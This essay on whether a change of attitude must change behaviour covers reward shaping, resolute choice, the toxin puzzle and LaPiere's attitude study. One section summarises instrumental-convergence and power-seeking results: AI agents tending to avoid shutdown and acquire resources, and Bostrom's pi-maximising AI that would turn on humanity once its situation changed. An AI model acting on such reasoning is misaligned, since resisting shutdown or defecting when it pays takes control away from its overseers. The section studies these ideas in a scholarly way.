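The positive term on each line cancels the negative term on the next. The only terms left are −Φ(s), from the start, and one from the end of the path. The last term is zero if the task ends, and discounting shrinks it to nothing if the task goes on forever. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s) whatever path the agent takes, which gives

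Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the value with the bonuses included. The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the act. Every act available in s loses the same amount, so the best act remains the best. Since the gaps between acts don't change either, a policy that was nearly optimal before remains nearly optimal by the same amount.

In a small example, an agent starts in state s0 and can go through either state s1 or state s2. The first step gives no reward on either route. The second gives a reward of 10 on the route through s1 and 8 on the route through s2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent goes through s1.

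Now set Φ(s1) = −5 and leave the other potentials at 0. Entering s1 brings an added reward of 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, and leaving it brings 0 − (−5) = 5. The first step of that route now pays −4.5 and the second pays 15, so the route is worth

−4.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 9

as before. The other route is still worth 7.2. If the trainer also set Φ(s0) = 2, both routes would lose 2 and be worth 7 and 5.2, leaving the gap at 1.8.

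A penalty of 4.5 for entering s1 would, on its own, lower the value of the first route to 4.5, and the agent would go through s2. The shaped penalty does not change the agent's choice because the reward for leaving s1 exactly offsets it.

The result covers the best policy but not what an agent does while it is still looking for one. Trainers add such bonuses to change how an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these bonuses with one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how good each act is, based on the same potentials. The two learners update their estimates identically throughout, and their behaviour is indistinguishable for a broad class of ways of choosing acts. During learning, the bonuses therefore work more like a change in the agent's initial beliefs than a change in what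 it wants.

### Which reward changes stay hidden

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding potential-based bonuses is the only change that is safe in every environment. Any other change could, in some environment, leave the agent with a worse policy by the original standard. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to cases where the trainer already knows certain things about how the environment works. It compares potential-based bonuses to gauge transformations in physics, which change the numbers in a description without changing anything measurable. For example, adding 100 volts to every voltage in a circuit leaves the currents unchanged.

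Many more changes can stay hidden if the environment is fixed. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which ones for several kinds of agent. For an agent that always acts optimally, a hidden change can give each state any new value, as long as the rewards are set so that the acts that were best there are worth exactly that value and every other act is worth less, by any amount. Only changes of this kind guarantee that the agent's optimal policies stay the same. A change within the margin is a special case. In the two-route example, the reward after s1 could fall from 10 to 8.5, and the first route would be worth 7.65, still more than the second route's 7.2.

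An agent's preference between two things can even reverse without changing its best choice. Suppose an agent can get a radio or a clock only by buying a ticket that wins one or the other with equal chances. It values the radio at 4 and the clock at 6, so the ticket is worth 5 to it. Later it comes to value the radio at 8 and the clock at 2. It now prefers the radio, but the ticket is still worth 5, so it buys the ticket at the same prices as before. Skalse and colleagues call such a change redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible results of an act without changing the average.

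Fewer changes stay hidden if the agent doesn't always take the best act. The Boltzmann model, a common model of noisy choice, makes the probability of each act proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means less noise. With β = 0.5, the vase owner would behave as follows.

| Values of keeping, selling and breaking | Keeps | Sells | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
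| 7, 6, 0 | 61.1% | 37.1% | 1.8% |
| 15, 11, 5 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 20, 12, 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |

Keeping the vase is the most likely act in every row, but the fall from 10 to 7 triples the chance of a sale. Doubling the utilities also changes the probabilities, because it makes the noise smaller by comparison. Skalse and colleagues proved that redistribution and potential-based bonuses are the only changes that leave this kind of agent's choice probabilities the same. If people choose at all like this, and if a changed probability counts as changed behaviour, small changes in attitude affect behaviour more often than the simple vase example suggests. The effect would still be hard to see in someone who makes the choice only once.

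An observer who sees only an agent's actions learns less than one who knows its whole policy. The agent that always goes through s1 never visits s2, so nobody sees what it would do there. Its attitudes toward things beyond s2 can change considerably without affecting any step it takes, as long as the route through s2 doesn't become worth more than the route through s1. Anyone inferring preferences from choices can therefore only narrow them down to a set of possibilities.

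### Different aims served by the same means

An agent can also lose all its liking for an object and still treat it just as well, because the object is useful. Suppose the vase owner stops caring about the vase but learns that a collector will buy it next month for a price worth 9. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 8.1, more than the 6 the owner could get by selling today. The owner will keep the vase until the collector comes, and will even pay a little to protect it.

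Some things are useful for so many purposes that agents with very different aims may all have reason to want them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

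Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. A woman could go from admiring her government to despising it and still send in the same tax return every year.

Bostrom qualified the idea by noting that whether something is worth having depends on the resources needed to get it and on the agent's circumstances, so an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. He also described a case in which an agent might change its own goals. If part of its utility function takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete it.

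*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the argument mathematically. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign these values, and going left is best only in the two where death is worth 10. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit turns each of these two assignments into one where going right is best. Going right is therefore best in the other four assignments, even though they differ on which fruit is worth more.

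Turner and colleagues proved similar results for a large class of environments. Roughly, if the options that follow one act include a copy of the options that follow another, then at least as many reward functions favour the first act as favour the second. They count by taking any reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states. An agent that has been shut down cannot reach any other state, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. They also apply this reasoning to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so optimal policies tend not to break it right away, whether or not the reward function assigns any value to vases.

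These theorems describe how common a choice is across different goals, but they do not guarantee that a particular change of goal will leave the choice the same. In the Pac-Man example, the agent can switch from one of the six assignments to a different one in 30 ways. Only 14 of these leave its first move the same, so a random switch is slightly more likely than not to change that move. If there were a thousand possible outcomes and only one was immediate death, a random reassignment would change the first move only about once in 500 times. An agent's choice to stay alive therefore reveals less about what it wants when staying alive lets it reach more outcomes.

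The theorems are also limited to agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can observe completely. They treat every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues also give an example of an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. They showed that similar tendencies arise in any decision procedure that one can redirect from one set of outcomes to a larger one by rearranging its inputs. These procedures include one that ignores its utilities and picks an outcome at random. Changing its utilities doesn't change how it behaves, but numbers that play no part in an agent's decisions are hardly its attitudes. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a system trained on a reward function may not pursue that reward.

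### Whether anything has really changed

Someone who thinks preferences are just patterns of choice may object that if an agent's choices are the same, its attitudes have not changed. The objection is right about affine changes, at least for an agent that always takes the best act. An owner with utilities of 25, 17 and 5 would act the same as one with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, whatever the options and the odds. Unless there is some further fact about how strongly the agent cares overall, the two sets of utilities describe the same attitudes.

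Potential-based bonuses are slightly harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent in the two-route example sometimes starts in s1 and sometimes in another state, s3, where the next step gives a reward of 12. Without the bonuses, starting in s1 is worth 10 and starting in s3 is worth 12. With them, starting in s1 is worth 15, so the agent now ranks it above s3. This never affects what the agent does, because it cannot choose where to start. If it could, entering s1 would be a step with its own penalty of 4.5, and the agent would again prefer s3, by 10.8 to 9. Skalse and colleagues proved that preferences among whole histories can reveal these bonuses unless every starting state has the same potential. Such a preference resembles Milligan's example of wishing that the past had been different.

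What the rewards measure also matters. Two patients might go to the dentist equally often, though one feels little about it and the other dreads the waiting room, then feels just enough relief on leaving to offset the dread. The patients clearly differ if rewards measure how the visit feels, but not if rewards are only a device for predicting choices.

The objection fails for changes within the margin. Suppose the vase owner gets a cat, and the chance of the vase breaking rises from 10% to 20%. When an intact vase was worth 10, the owner would still have kept it, since keeping it would have had an expected utility of 8, compared with 6 for selling. Now that an intact vase is worth 7, keeping it has an expected utility of only 5.6, so the owner sells. A better offer would have the same effect even without the cat. If a buyer offered a price worth 8, the owner would have refused before but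 would accept now. In both cases, the owner already liked the vase less before the cat or the buyer arrived.

An agent that treats something well only because it is useful is in a similar position. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because this is the best way to get more digits. If its situation changed so that it expected more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once, even though its goal was the same.

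Redistribution can hide even larger differences. The ticket would still be worth 5 to an agent that valued the radio at 480 and the clock at −470. If the chance of winning the radio rose from 50% to 60%, the ticket would be worth 100 to this agent, but only 4.8 to one with the original values of 4 and 6. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that two reward functions can lead to identical behaviour in one environment but differ arbitrarily in the value they give to every act whose outcomes have different odds in another. The result requires that the reward can depend on an act's outcome, as it does with the two prizes.

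A defender of the necessity claim can reply that the agent's dispositions change in all these cases. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result supports this reply for an expected-utility agent, because any change in its utilities that is not affine will change its choice between some pair of gambles. If dispositions include what the agent would do with every conceivable gamble, the weakest version of the claim is therefore true of that agent. But the gambles that would reveal the change may be impossible in its environment. If the risk to the vase can never go above 10%, and no buyer can ever offer a price worth more than 6, the owner will keep the vase for as long as it lasts, whether keeping it is worth 10 or 7.

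## A person who keeps a resolution after her preference has shifted

A woman drinks wine with dinner. In the morning, stopping at one glass is worth 8 to her and drinking a second is worth 5. By evening, with the first glass empty and the bottle on the table, stopping is worth 7 and drinking a second is worth 9. The next day she again prefers stopping. Suppose she resolved on the first morning to stop at one glass, and did so that evening.

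The vase owner kept its vase because it still ranked that act highest, but this woman's ranking has reversed. Her new attitude is also about exactly what she is deciding, whether to have a second glass at this dinner, so it meets Ajzen and Fishbein's condition for expecting behaviour to follow. If she makes no mistake in leaving the bottle alone, her case is a serious problem for the rational reading of the necessity claim.

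Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes a very similar case from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of planning. Ann loves beer at dinner and a good book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she briefly prefers a second, but she doesn't feel compelled to drink it and could act either way.

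The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) traces many such reversals to the way people and other animals discount later rewards. Suppose a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. The wine is a reward of 10, and a clear head the next morning is a reward of 14. At breakfast, the wine is half a day away and worth 10/1.5, or about 6.7, while the clear head is a day away and worth 14/2, or 7. At dinner, the wine is worth 10 and the clear head 14/1.5, or about 9.3, so the wine is now worth more. A fixed discount factor would never produce this reversal, because each hour of waiting would raise both values in the same proportion.

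### Three ways to choose

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen takes the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice from a 1950s article by the economist Robert Strotz. McClennen defends a third way of choosing, which he calls resolute.

A myopic chooser acts on her current preferences and does not consider that they may change. She plans at breakfast to stop at one glass with dinner, then drinks a second because by then she prefers to.

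A sophisticated chooser predicts at breakfast that she will drink if there is wine left, so she pays 1 to have the rest of the bottle removed, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. By her morning ranking, she gets 8 − 1 = 7, which is better than the 5 she would get by drinking. She would pay anything up to 3. If removal cost 4, she would keep the bottle and drink from it like the myopic chooser, but she would have expected to.

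A resolute chooser decides at breakfast not to drink at dinner, and she abstains then with the bottle in front of her. If the payment also costs 1 by the evening ranking, the three compare as follows.

| Chooser | What she does | Value by morning ranking | Value by evening ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Drinks | 5 | 9 |
| Sophisticated | Pays 1 and abstains | 7 | 6 |
| Resolute | Abstains | 8 | 7 |

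The resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one by both rankings, since she has the same dinner without paying for it. McClennen (1993) has this kind of advantage in mind in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, where he complains that under the standard theory of rational choice, people can treat a rule only as a maxim, never as a real constraint, and so have to settle for second best.

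Her advantage over the myopic chooser is less clear, because her evening ranking gives drinking 9 and abstaining 7. Adding the utilities from the two rankings doesn't settle the matter. Abstaining totals 15 and drinking 14, but doubling her evening utilities would put drinking ahead, 23 to 22, without changing any of her evening choices.

Resolute choice also violates separability, the principle that an agent should make each decision as if her choices began there, whatever she planned earlier. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, observes that resolute choice makes sense only if the earlier and later choosers are the same person, since one independent agent can't decide for another. This condition poses little difficulty for the woman at dinner, who remembers making the decision and will face its consequences the next morning.

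### What a resolution does

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton (2003) defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary inclinations that the person expects to have. A person is weak-willed if she drops a resolution because of the desires she made it to withstand, unless she had good reason to drop it. If she drops an ordinary plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals to her more, she is only fickle.

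If the woman reconsidered her resolution at dinner, she would decide against it, because by then she prefers to break it. Holton therefore distinguishes revising a resolution from reconsidering it. He argues that reconsidering a resolution already suspends it, and compares this to taking the bolts off a sluice to feel the force of the water. She can remind herself of what she decided, and why, without reopening the question.

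Holton finds support in experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who told children that they could ring a bell at any time to get one cookie, or get two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting, even when they were looking at the two they would get for it. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies prompts a child to reconsider whether to wait.

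Holton's account also answers the worry that people could create reasons at will if intending to do something were itself a reason to do it. On his view, the resolution gives the woman a reason not to reopen the question at dinner, and the policy of not reopening such questions is reasonable because people who can follow it are generally better at achieving their own long-term goals. In *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield (2010) also count resolve as a distinct rational capacity.

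Temptation can alter judgements as well as desires. Metapsychology's review of Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes experiments by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller in which children could have a less preferred sweet at once or wait for the one they liked better. When the two were close in value, children under strong temptation tended to think less of the sweet they had originally preferred. If the woman's judgement shifts in this way, she seems to act against what she now believes is best by keeping her resolution. Holton denies this in the abstract of *Rational Resolve* (2004), reprinted in his *Bibliography*. He argues that a resolute person's change of belief is "not actual but merely potential", because she never takes up the question of what it would be best to do.

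If he is right, the woman at dinner wants the wine more than she wants to abstain, but she has not concluded that drinking it would be better. Her case then counts against the necessity claim about wanting and liking, but less clearly against the one about judgements of value. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) discusses a harder case, in which someone judges that she should smoke one last time. She now disagrees with her past judgement, and the paper proposes that attending to this disagreement can make it rational for her to keep her resolution.

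Holton came to describe a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that whatever tempts a person to drink will also tempt her to reconsider, so the second intention fails along with the first. She replaces it with a desire not to reconsider. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overcome this desire just as easily. Both objections concern how well resolutions work, so they don't show that a woman who keeps her resolution has done anything irrational.

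### The toxin puzzle

Resolute choice looks less attractive in a case that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

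Let the money be worth 100 and the illness −10. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 90, and never forming the intention is worth 0. By the afternoon, you either have the money or you don't, and drinking makes you worse off by 10 in both cases. If you foresee this at midnight, you will expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do what you are confident you won't do, so you get nothing.

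David Gauthier and McClennen both held that a rational person would form the plan and then drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, even if that sometimes means not choosing the best act at a given moment. People who carry out plans that were worth adopting get 90, while people who always pick the best remaining act get 0 from the billionaire.

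It is doubtful that an act is rational just because it comes from a disposition worth having. In Derek Parfit's example, a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe, and will probably kill them all even if he does. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he reels about the room inviting the robber to kill the children. Since threats no longer work on him, the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Moe was rational to take the drug, but that doesn't make his raving rational. Someone might likewise say that even if it is rational to become disposed to drink the toxin, that doesn't make drinking it rational.

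Holton argues that once you reconsider in the afternoon, you should decide not to drink the toxin. He finds it less clear whether you should reconsider at all, and offers like the billionaire's are too rare for anyone to have formed a habit of not reconsidering. But if a perverse god gave the necessities of life only to people who sincerely intended to undergo pointless suffering later, parents would bring up their children never to reconsider such intentions. Exchanges of favours are an everyday case with the same structure. If you help me first, I already have what I wanted when my turn comes, but you would not have helped if you had expected me to reconsider.

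In the toxin puzzle, unlike the wine case, your attitude stays the same. You dislike being ill as much at midnight as in the afternoon, and the only change in between is that you have received the money. The puzzle therefore tests one argument for resolute choice, and someone who would pour the toxin away can still think the woman was right to leave the wine.

### Did she act against her preference?

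Others think that a rational person always acts on the preferences she has now. Macintosh (1993) holds in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* that the idea of choosing means to ends includes the claim that someone who prefers x to y chooses x when those are the options. He adds that anyone who knowingly makes y more likely "must really have preferred y".

This rules out the resolute woman as described. Either she is irrational or she preferred to abstain that evening after all. Perhaps keeping her resolution was worth 3 to her, so that at dinner abstaining was really worth 10 and the wine 9.

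Holton discusses this desire to be resolute and grants that it often helps. But he argues that if it were the whole explanation, keeping a resolution would feel like a stronger desire overcoming a weaker one, whereas it usually feels like an effort against what one wants. He concedes that choosing from an attractive menu can also be an effort, so the feeling isn't conclusive. A stronger objection to adding the 3 is that if an observer may add whatever number makes the chosen option rank highest, nobody could ever act against a preference, and no one could fail to follow the advice "act on your present preference".

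Her choices alone don't show whether her preference has shifted. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) points out a related difficulty: if a person makes a plan and doesn't carry it out, her actions don't show that she ever had it. The resolute woman does carry out her plan, but her actions don't show the shift in her preference, because she acts just like someone who was never tempted. An observer would have to ask her at the table, or see what she did if the resolution lapsed. If a friend convinced her that she had only resolved to start tomorrow, she would pour the second glass, while a woman who had never been tempted would not. Her disposition to drink has therefore changed even though her conduct at dinner has not.

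### Changing the preference instead

Macintosh argues that rational people can win the billionaire's money, and that they should do so by changing what they want. Suppose you want as many of my marbles as you can get, and I am tired of guarding them. I offer you five on condition that you come to want exactly five. You will get none if you keep wanting as many as possible, so the best way to satisfy your present preference is to give it up. In the toxin case, you should likewise come to want to drink the toxin, and you will then prefer drinking it to not drinking it.

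Macintosh's general test is that a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would do more to bring about what the first set aims at. He applies it even when the new preference is bound to be frustrated. If you want marbles, and I will give you five only if you come to hate them, you should come to hate them, although you will then have five and want none. Macintosh defends securing something you will no longer want when you get it by pointing to life insurance, which people buy even though they will not be there to want anything when it pays out. On his account, a choice is rational because it serves what the person wants when she chooses.

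He thinks a rational person's preferences would adjust by themselves once she saw the advantage, much as beliefs adjust to evidence. If they didn't, she might change them through conditioning, hypnotherapy or spending time with different people.

This works better for the toxin than for the wine. At breakfast, the woman would do well to become someone who will still prefer to abstain at dinner. Bruxvoort recommends a slow version of this, arguing that the most rational way to resist temptation is to cultivate a character that doesn't feel it. But if the woman still prefers the wine when she reaches dinner, that preference passes Macintosh's test, because keeping it is the surest way to get the second glass she wants. On his theory, she should then drink.

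The proposal also does not remove the disagreement about the necessity claim. An agent that always brought its preferences into line before acting would satisfy the claim in its rational form. Most people cannot do this by the time they have to act, and the disagreement is about what they should do then.

### How she will see it tomorrow

Bratman takes a position between resolute choice and acting on one's present preference. He holds that a planner is under a general rational pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that she should take seriously how she will see matters when the plan is complete. Other things being equal, she should not depart from the plan in a way she will later regret.

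This no-regret condition has different implications in the two cases. The next day the woman will again rank abstaining above drinking, by 8 to 5, so she should abstain, because she would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Someone who takes the billionaire's money and pours away the toxin will have nothing to regret the next day, so the condition does not support drinking it. Bratman, unlike Gauthier, thinks drinking the toxin would be irrational.

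He doesn't treat regret as infallible, and in later work he moves closer to Macintosh's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now suggests that when rationality calls for sticking to a plan against one's current preferences, there may be "rational pressure" to change those preferences.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much here. If you break off from an important memo to browse the web, no single extra second will stop you finishing it, but enough of them will. You have to stop browsing early enough to finish, but you don't have to decide beforehand exactly when. For the woman with the wine, this would mean that she can rationally refuse a second glass she now prefers because of what she wants over months, whether or not she resolved to at breakfast.

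### Temptation or a change of mind

People also change their minds for good reasons, and keeping to an old plan can then be a fault. Holton's example is someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. After a day her thirst is far worse than she expected. If she persists, she shows stubbornness rather than strength of will. Bruxvoort makes a similar point about athletes, who can injure themselves by following a training plan too rigidly.

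Spohn argues that the usual models of choice cannot distinguish cases where it is sensible to protect a preference from cases where it is sensible to risk changing it. In one of his examples, a beautiful brochure makes him want a holiday that costs €3,000. He can commit himself tonight to booking it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether the excitement lasts. In another, he is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell ornate junk that he doesn't want. He can close his mind to them, or listen and risk being talked into buying. A decision tree represents both situations as the same choice between protecting his present preference and exposing it to an even chance of reversal. Yet it seems sensible to expose his preference for the holiday and to protect his preference not to buy junk.

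Spohn suggests that the tree leaves out whether the person regards the later standpoint as better or worse than the present one. The person judges that he will be soberer in the morning than he is while reading the brochure, and more flustered among the hawkers than he is before he meets them. Such judgements need not always favour calm, since someone may have learned that her rare enthusiasms are worth heeding.

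Huckleberry Finn shows that a shift under pressure can be for the better. He resolves to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but when the moment comes he can't do it. Holton says in the abstract of another paper that Huck plausibly does show weakness of will, yet few readers wish his will had been stronger. His feeling for Jim was a better guide than the principles behind his resolution, although he didn't see it that way.

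The woman with the wine could change in a similar, less dramatic way. Over a winter she might come to think that she has been needlessly strict, and that a long evening with friends matters more than a perfectly clear head. If she then prefers to have the second glass with dinner, both when she considers it at breakfast and when she is at the table, and no new pressure explains the change, she has no reason to keep refusing. At dinner she may be unable to tell whether she has changed her mind or is only tempted. She can abstain that night and see which she prefers in the morning.

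## Hotel keepers who refused guests only on paper, and students taught the ethics of eating meat

Between 1930 and 1932, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled widely in the United States with a young Chinese couple. Stereotypes of Chinese immigrants were strong at the time, and the law barred Chinese people from owning land. LaPiere worried about how hotels and restaurants would treat his companions, and he kept a record. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides on his study, they visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes, and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of the 251 places turned them away, an auto-camp that LaPiere described as "rather inferior". At 72 of the restaurants and cafés, they got better service than usual.

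Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to 250 of the establishments and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He received 128 answers, of which 118 were no, nine were unsure and one was yes. He also collected 128 answers from places the couple had never visited, and these were much the same, with 113 no, 14 unsure and one yes. Having served the couple seems to have made little difference to what people wrote.

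Many psychologists took the study as proof that attitudes and conduct have little to do with each other. It is less relevant to the necessity claim, because LaPiere compared one answer with one act and did not observe anyone's attitude changing. At most, his results could support the third step of the basic argument, that people with different attitudes may do the same thing. To show this, he would have needed to compare prejudiced hotel keepers with unprejudiced ones and find that both served the couple. But almost everyone refused on paper and almost everyone served in person, so there were hardly any differences to compare.

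### What the letters measured

The person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. A waiter or desk clerk might have welcomed them, and the owner might have written the reply. Ajzen and colleagues credit this objection to Dillehay, who raised it in 1973. If this happened at a particular hotel, perhaps no one there acted against their own attitude.

The visits also differed from the letter. LaPiere was usually with the couple, although they got service on 31 occasions when he was not. They were well dressed, spoke English without an accent and were, in his words, "skillful smilers". The letter asked about "members of the Chinese race", which probably made its readers imagine different people. A hotel keeper could dislike the people he imagined and have nothing against the couple without being inconsistent.

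The letter also asked what the owner would do, not how he felt about Chinese people. Ajzen and colleagues therefore treat the answers as intentions, and call the mismatch *literal inconsistency*, in which people say they will do one thing and do another. They distinguish this from *evaluative inconsistency*, in which a person's general liking for something does not match a particular act toward it. The woman who dislikes her neighbour and feeds his cat shows evaluative inconsistency, since she never said she would stop.

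Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere found a gap between people's true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures, which is not how psychologists later read him. For LaPiere, a social attitude was a pattern of behaviour in a certain kind of social situation, so the way hotel staff received the couple was itself the attitude. A questionnaire could obtain only "a verbal reaction to an entirely symbolic situation". If an attitude is a pattern of behaviour, a changed attitude must by definition change behaviour, and nothing that happened on the journey could have counted against that claim. Someone who thinks of an attitude as an evaluation will instead say that the owners were prejudiced, and that politeness or the wish for business kept most of them from acting on it.

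*The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) describes LaPiere's study as relatively robust but impossible to replicate today. Ajzen and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson that came fairly close. The researchers emailed bed and breakfasts about a honeymoon booking. The establishments refused or ignored requests from men in same-gender relationships more often than requests from men in heterosexual ones, but there was no such difference for women. When the researchers telephoned a different sample of establishments, all accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation.

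This experiment avoids one weakness of LaPiere's, because declining a booking by email turns a guest away. Owners could discriminate by email or by telephone, but it is harder to refuse someone by telephone. If the two samples held similar attitudes, the same prejudice led to refusal by email but not by telephone.

### Why the early correlations were so weak

In 1937, Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes toward cheating and then let them mark their own tests. He found almost no correlation between their attitudes and how much they cheated. By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared what people said with what they did. Alan Wicker reviewed this work in 1969 and reported that correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. Even at 0.30, differences in attitude account for only 9% of the variation in behaviour. Wicker doubted that people had stable attitudes behind both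 their words and their actions.

Some psychologists suspected that the people in these studies had hidden their real views. Researchers therefore tried to measure attitudes with disguised questionnaires and with physical signs that people can hardly control, such as sweating palms and widening pupils. According to Ajzen and colleagues, the few studies that compared these methods with ordinary questionnaires found that the ordinary questionnaires predicted behaviour better.

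Fishbein and Ajzen explained the results more successfully by arguing that the attitudes measured in these studies did not match the acts. Davidson and Jaccard tested this in 1979 by following married women's use of oral contraceptives for two years. They asked the women about increasingly specific attitudes.

| Attitude toward | Correlation with using oral contraceptives |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
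| Oral contraceptives | 0.32 |
| Using oral contraceptives | 0.53 |
| Using oral contraceptives during the next two years | 0.57 |

A woman who approves of birth control may use a method other than the pill, or none because she wants a child. Her general approval therefore predicts little about whether she takes the pill. Kraus found the same pattern in 1995 when he combined eight studies that had varied only how closely the attitude matched the act. Attitudes toward the specific act correlated with it at 0.54, and general attitudes at 0.13.

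The other way to make the measures of attitude and behaviour match is to keep the general attitude and count many acts. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes toward religion and which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. The attitudes typically predicted single behaviours poorly, but their correlations with the total across all 100 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

Adding up acts helps because the other influences on each act tend to cancel out. One person misses a service because she works on Sundays, and another gives no money because he has none, but neither obstacle affects most of the other 98 behaviours. Suppose that each act has a correlation of r with the attitude, and that everything else affecting the acts is independent from one act to the next. The correlation between the attitude and the total of n acts is then

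√(n × r² / (1 + (n − 1) × r²))

If each act correlates with the attitude at 0.2, ten acts together correlate with it at about 0.54, and a hundred at about 0.90. Fishbein and Ajzen's figures were lower, as one would expect, because some influences other than a person's own attitude, such as living with devout parents, affect many religious acts at once, and no questionnaire measures an attitude perfectly.

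These results suggest that attitudes affect behaviour, but often not the particular act an investigator measures. If someone grows fonder of her church, we can expect her to do more for it, but we cannot predict whether she will give money or organise the picnic. This fits a weak version of the necessity claim, in which a change of attitude must affect at least one act toward the object.

Correlations like these, however, can't establish or refute even the weak version, because they compare different people. In the earlier example, the help a person gives is the sum of liking and duty, so every change in liking changes the help. But if people differ greatly in duty and only slightly in liking, the correlation between liking and help will be close to zero. Wicker's figures are therefore much better evidence against predicting a stranger's behaviour from a questionnaire than against the claim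 that a change in a person's attitude must change her behaviour.

The correlations are also higher when people have something at stake. In 1982, Sivacek and Crano asked students about a proposed exam that they would have to pass to graduate. They recorded whether the students signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign and how many hours they promised. The correlations between attitude and single acts ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and from 0.60 to 0.74 among the third whom it would affect most. For all three acts combined, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.82. A student who would graduate before the exam began could dislike the idea and still have little reason to campaign against it.

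Attitudes also tend to predict behaviour better when people have direct experience of the object. Regan and Fazio (1977) let one group of students try several kinds of puzzle, while another group only heard the puzzles described and saw solved examples. In a free period afterwards, interest in a kind of puzzle correlated with two measures of playing it at 0.51 and 0.54 in the first group, but at 0.22 and 0.20 in the second. Ajzen and colleagues attribute such differences largely to how stable the attitudes are. People who have only heard about a puzzle are more likely to change their minds once they try it, and their behaviour may then follow their new attitude rather than the one they reported.

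### Attitude against cost

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that LaPiere's hotel keepers had been consistent. It takes a good deal more prejudice to turn away two polite people standing at the desk than to write "no" in a letter. A very prejudiced owner would do both, an unprejudiced one would do neither, and a moderately prejudiced one would refuse only on paper. Campbell thought most of them were in this last group.

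His explanation rules out accepting Chinese guests on paper and then refusing them in person. LaPiere's counts fit this very well, since only one place refused the couple in person and only one of the places they had visited replied that it would accept Chinese guests.

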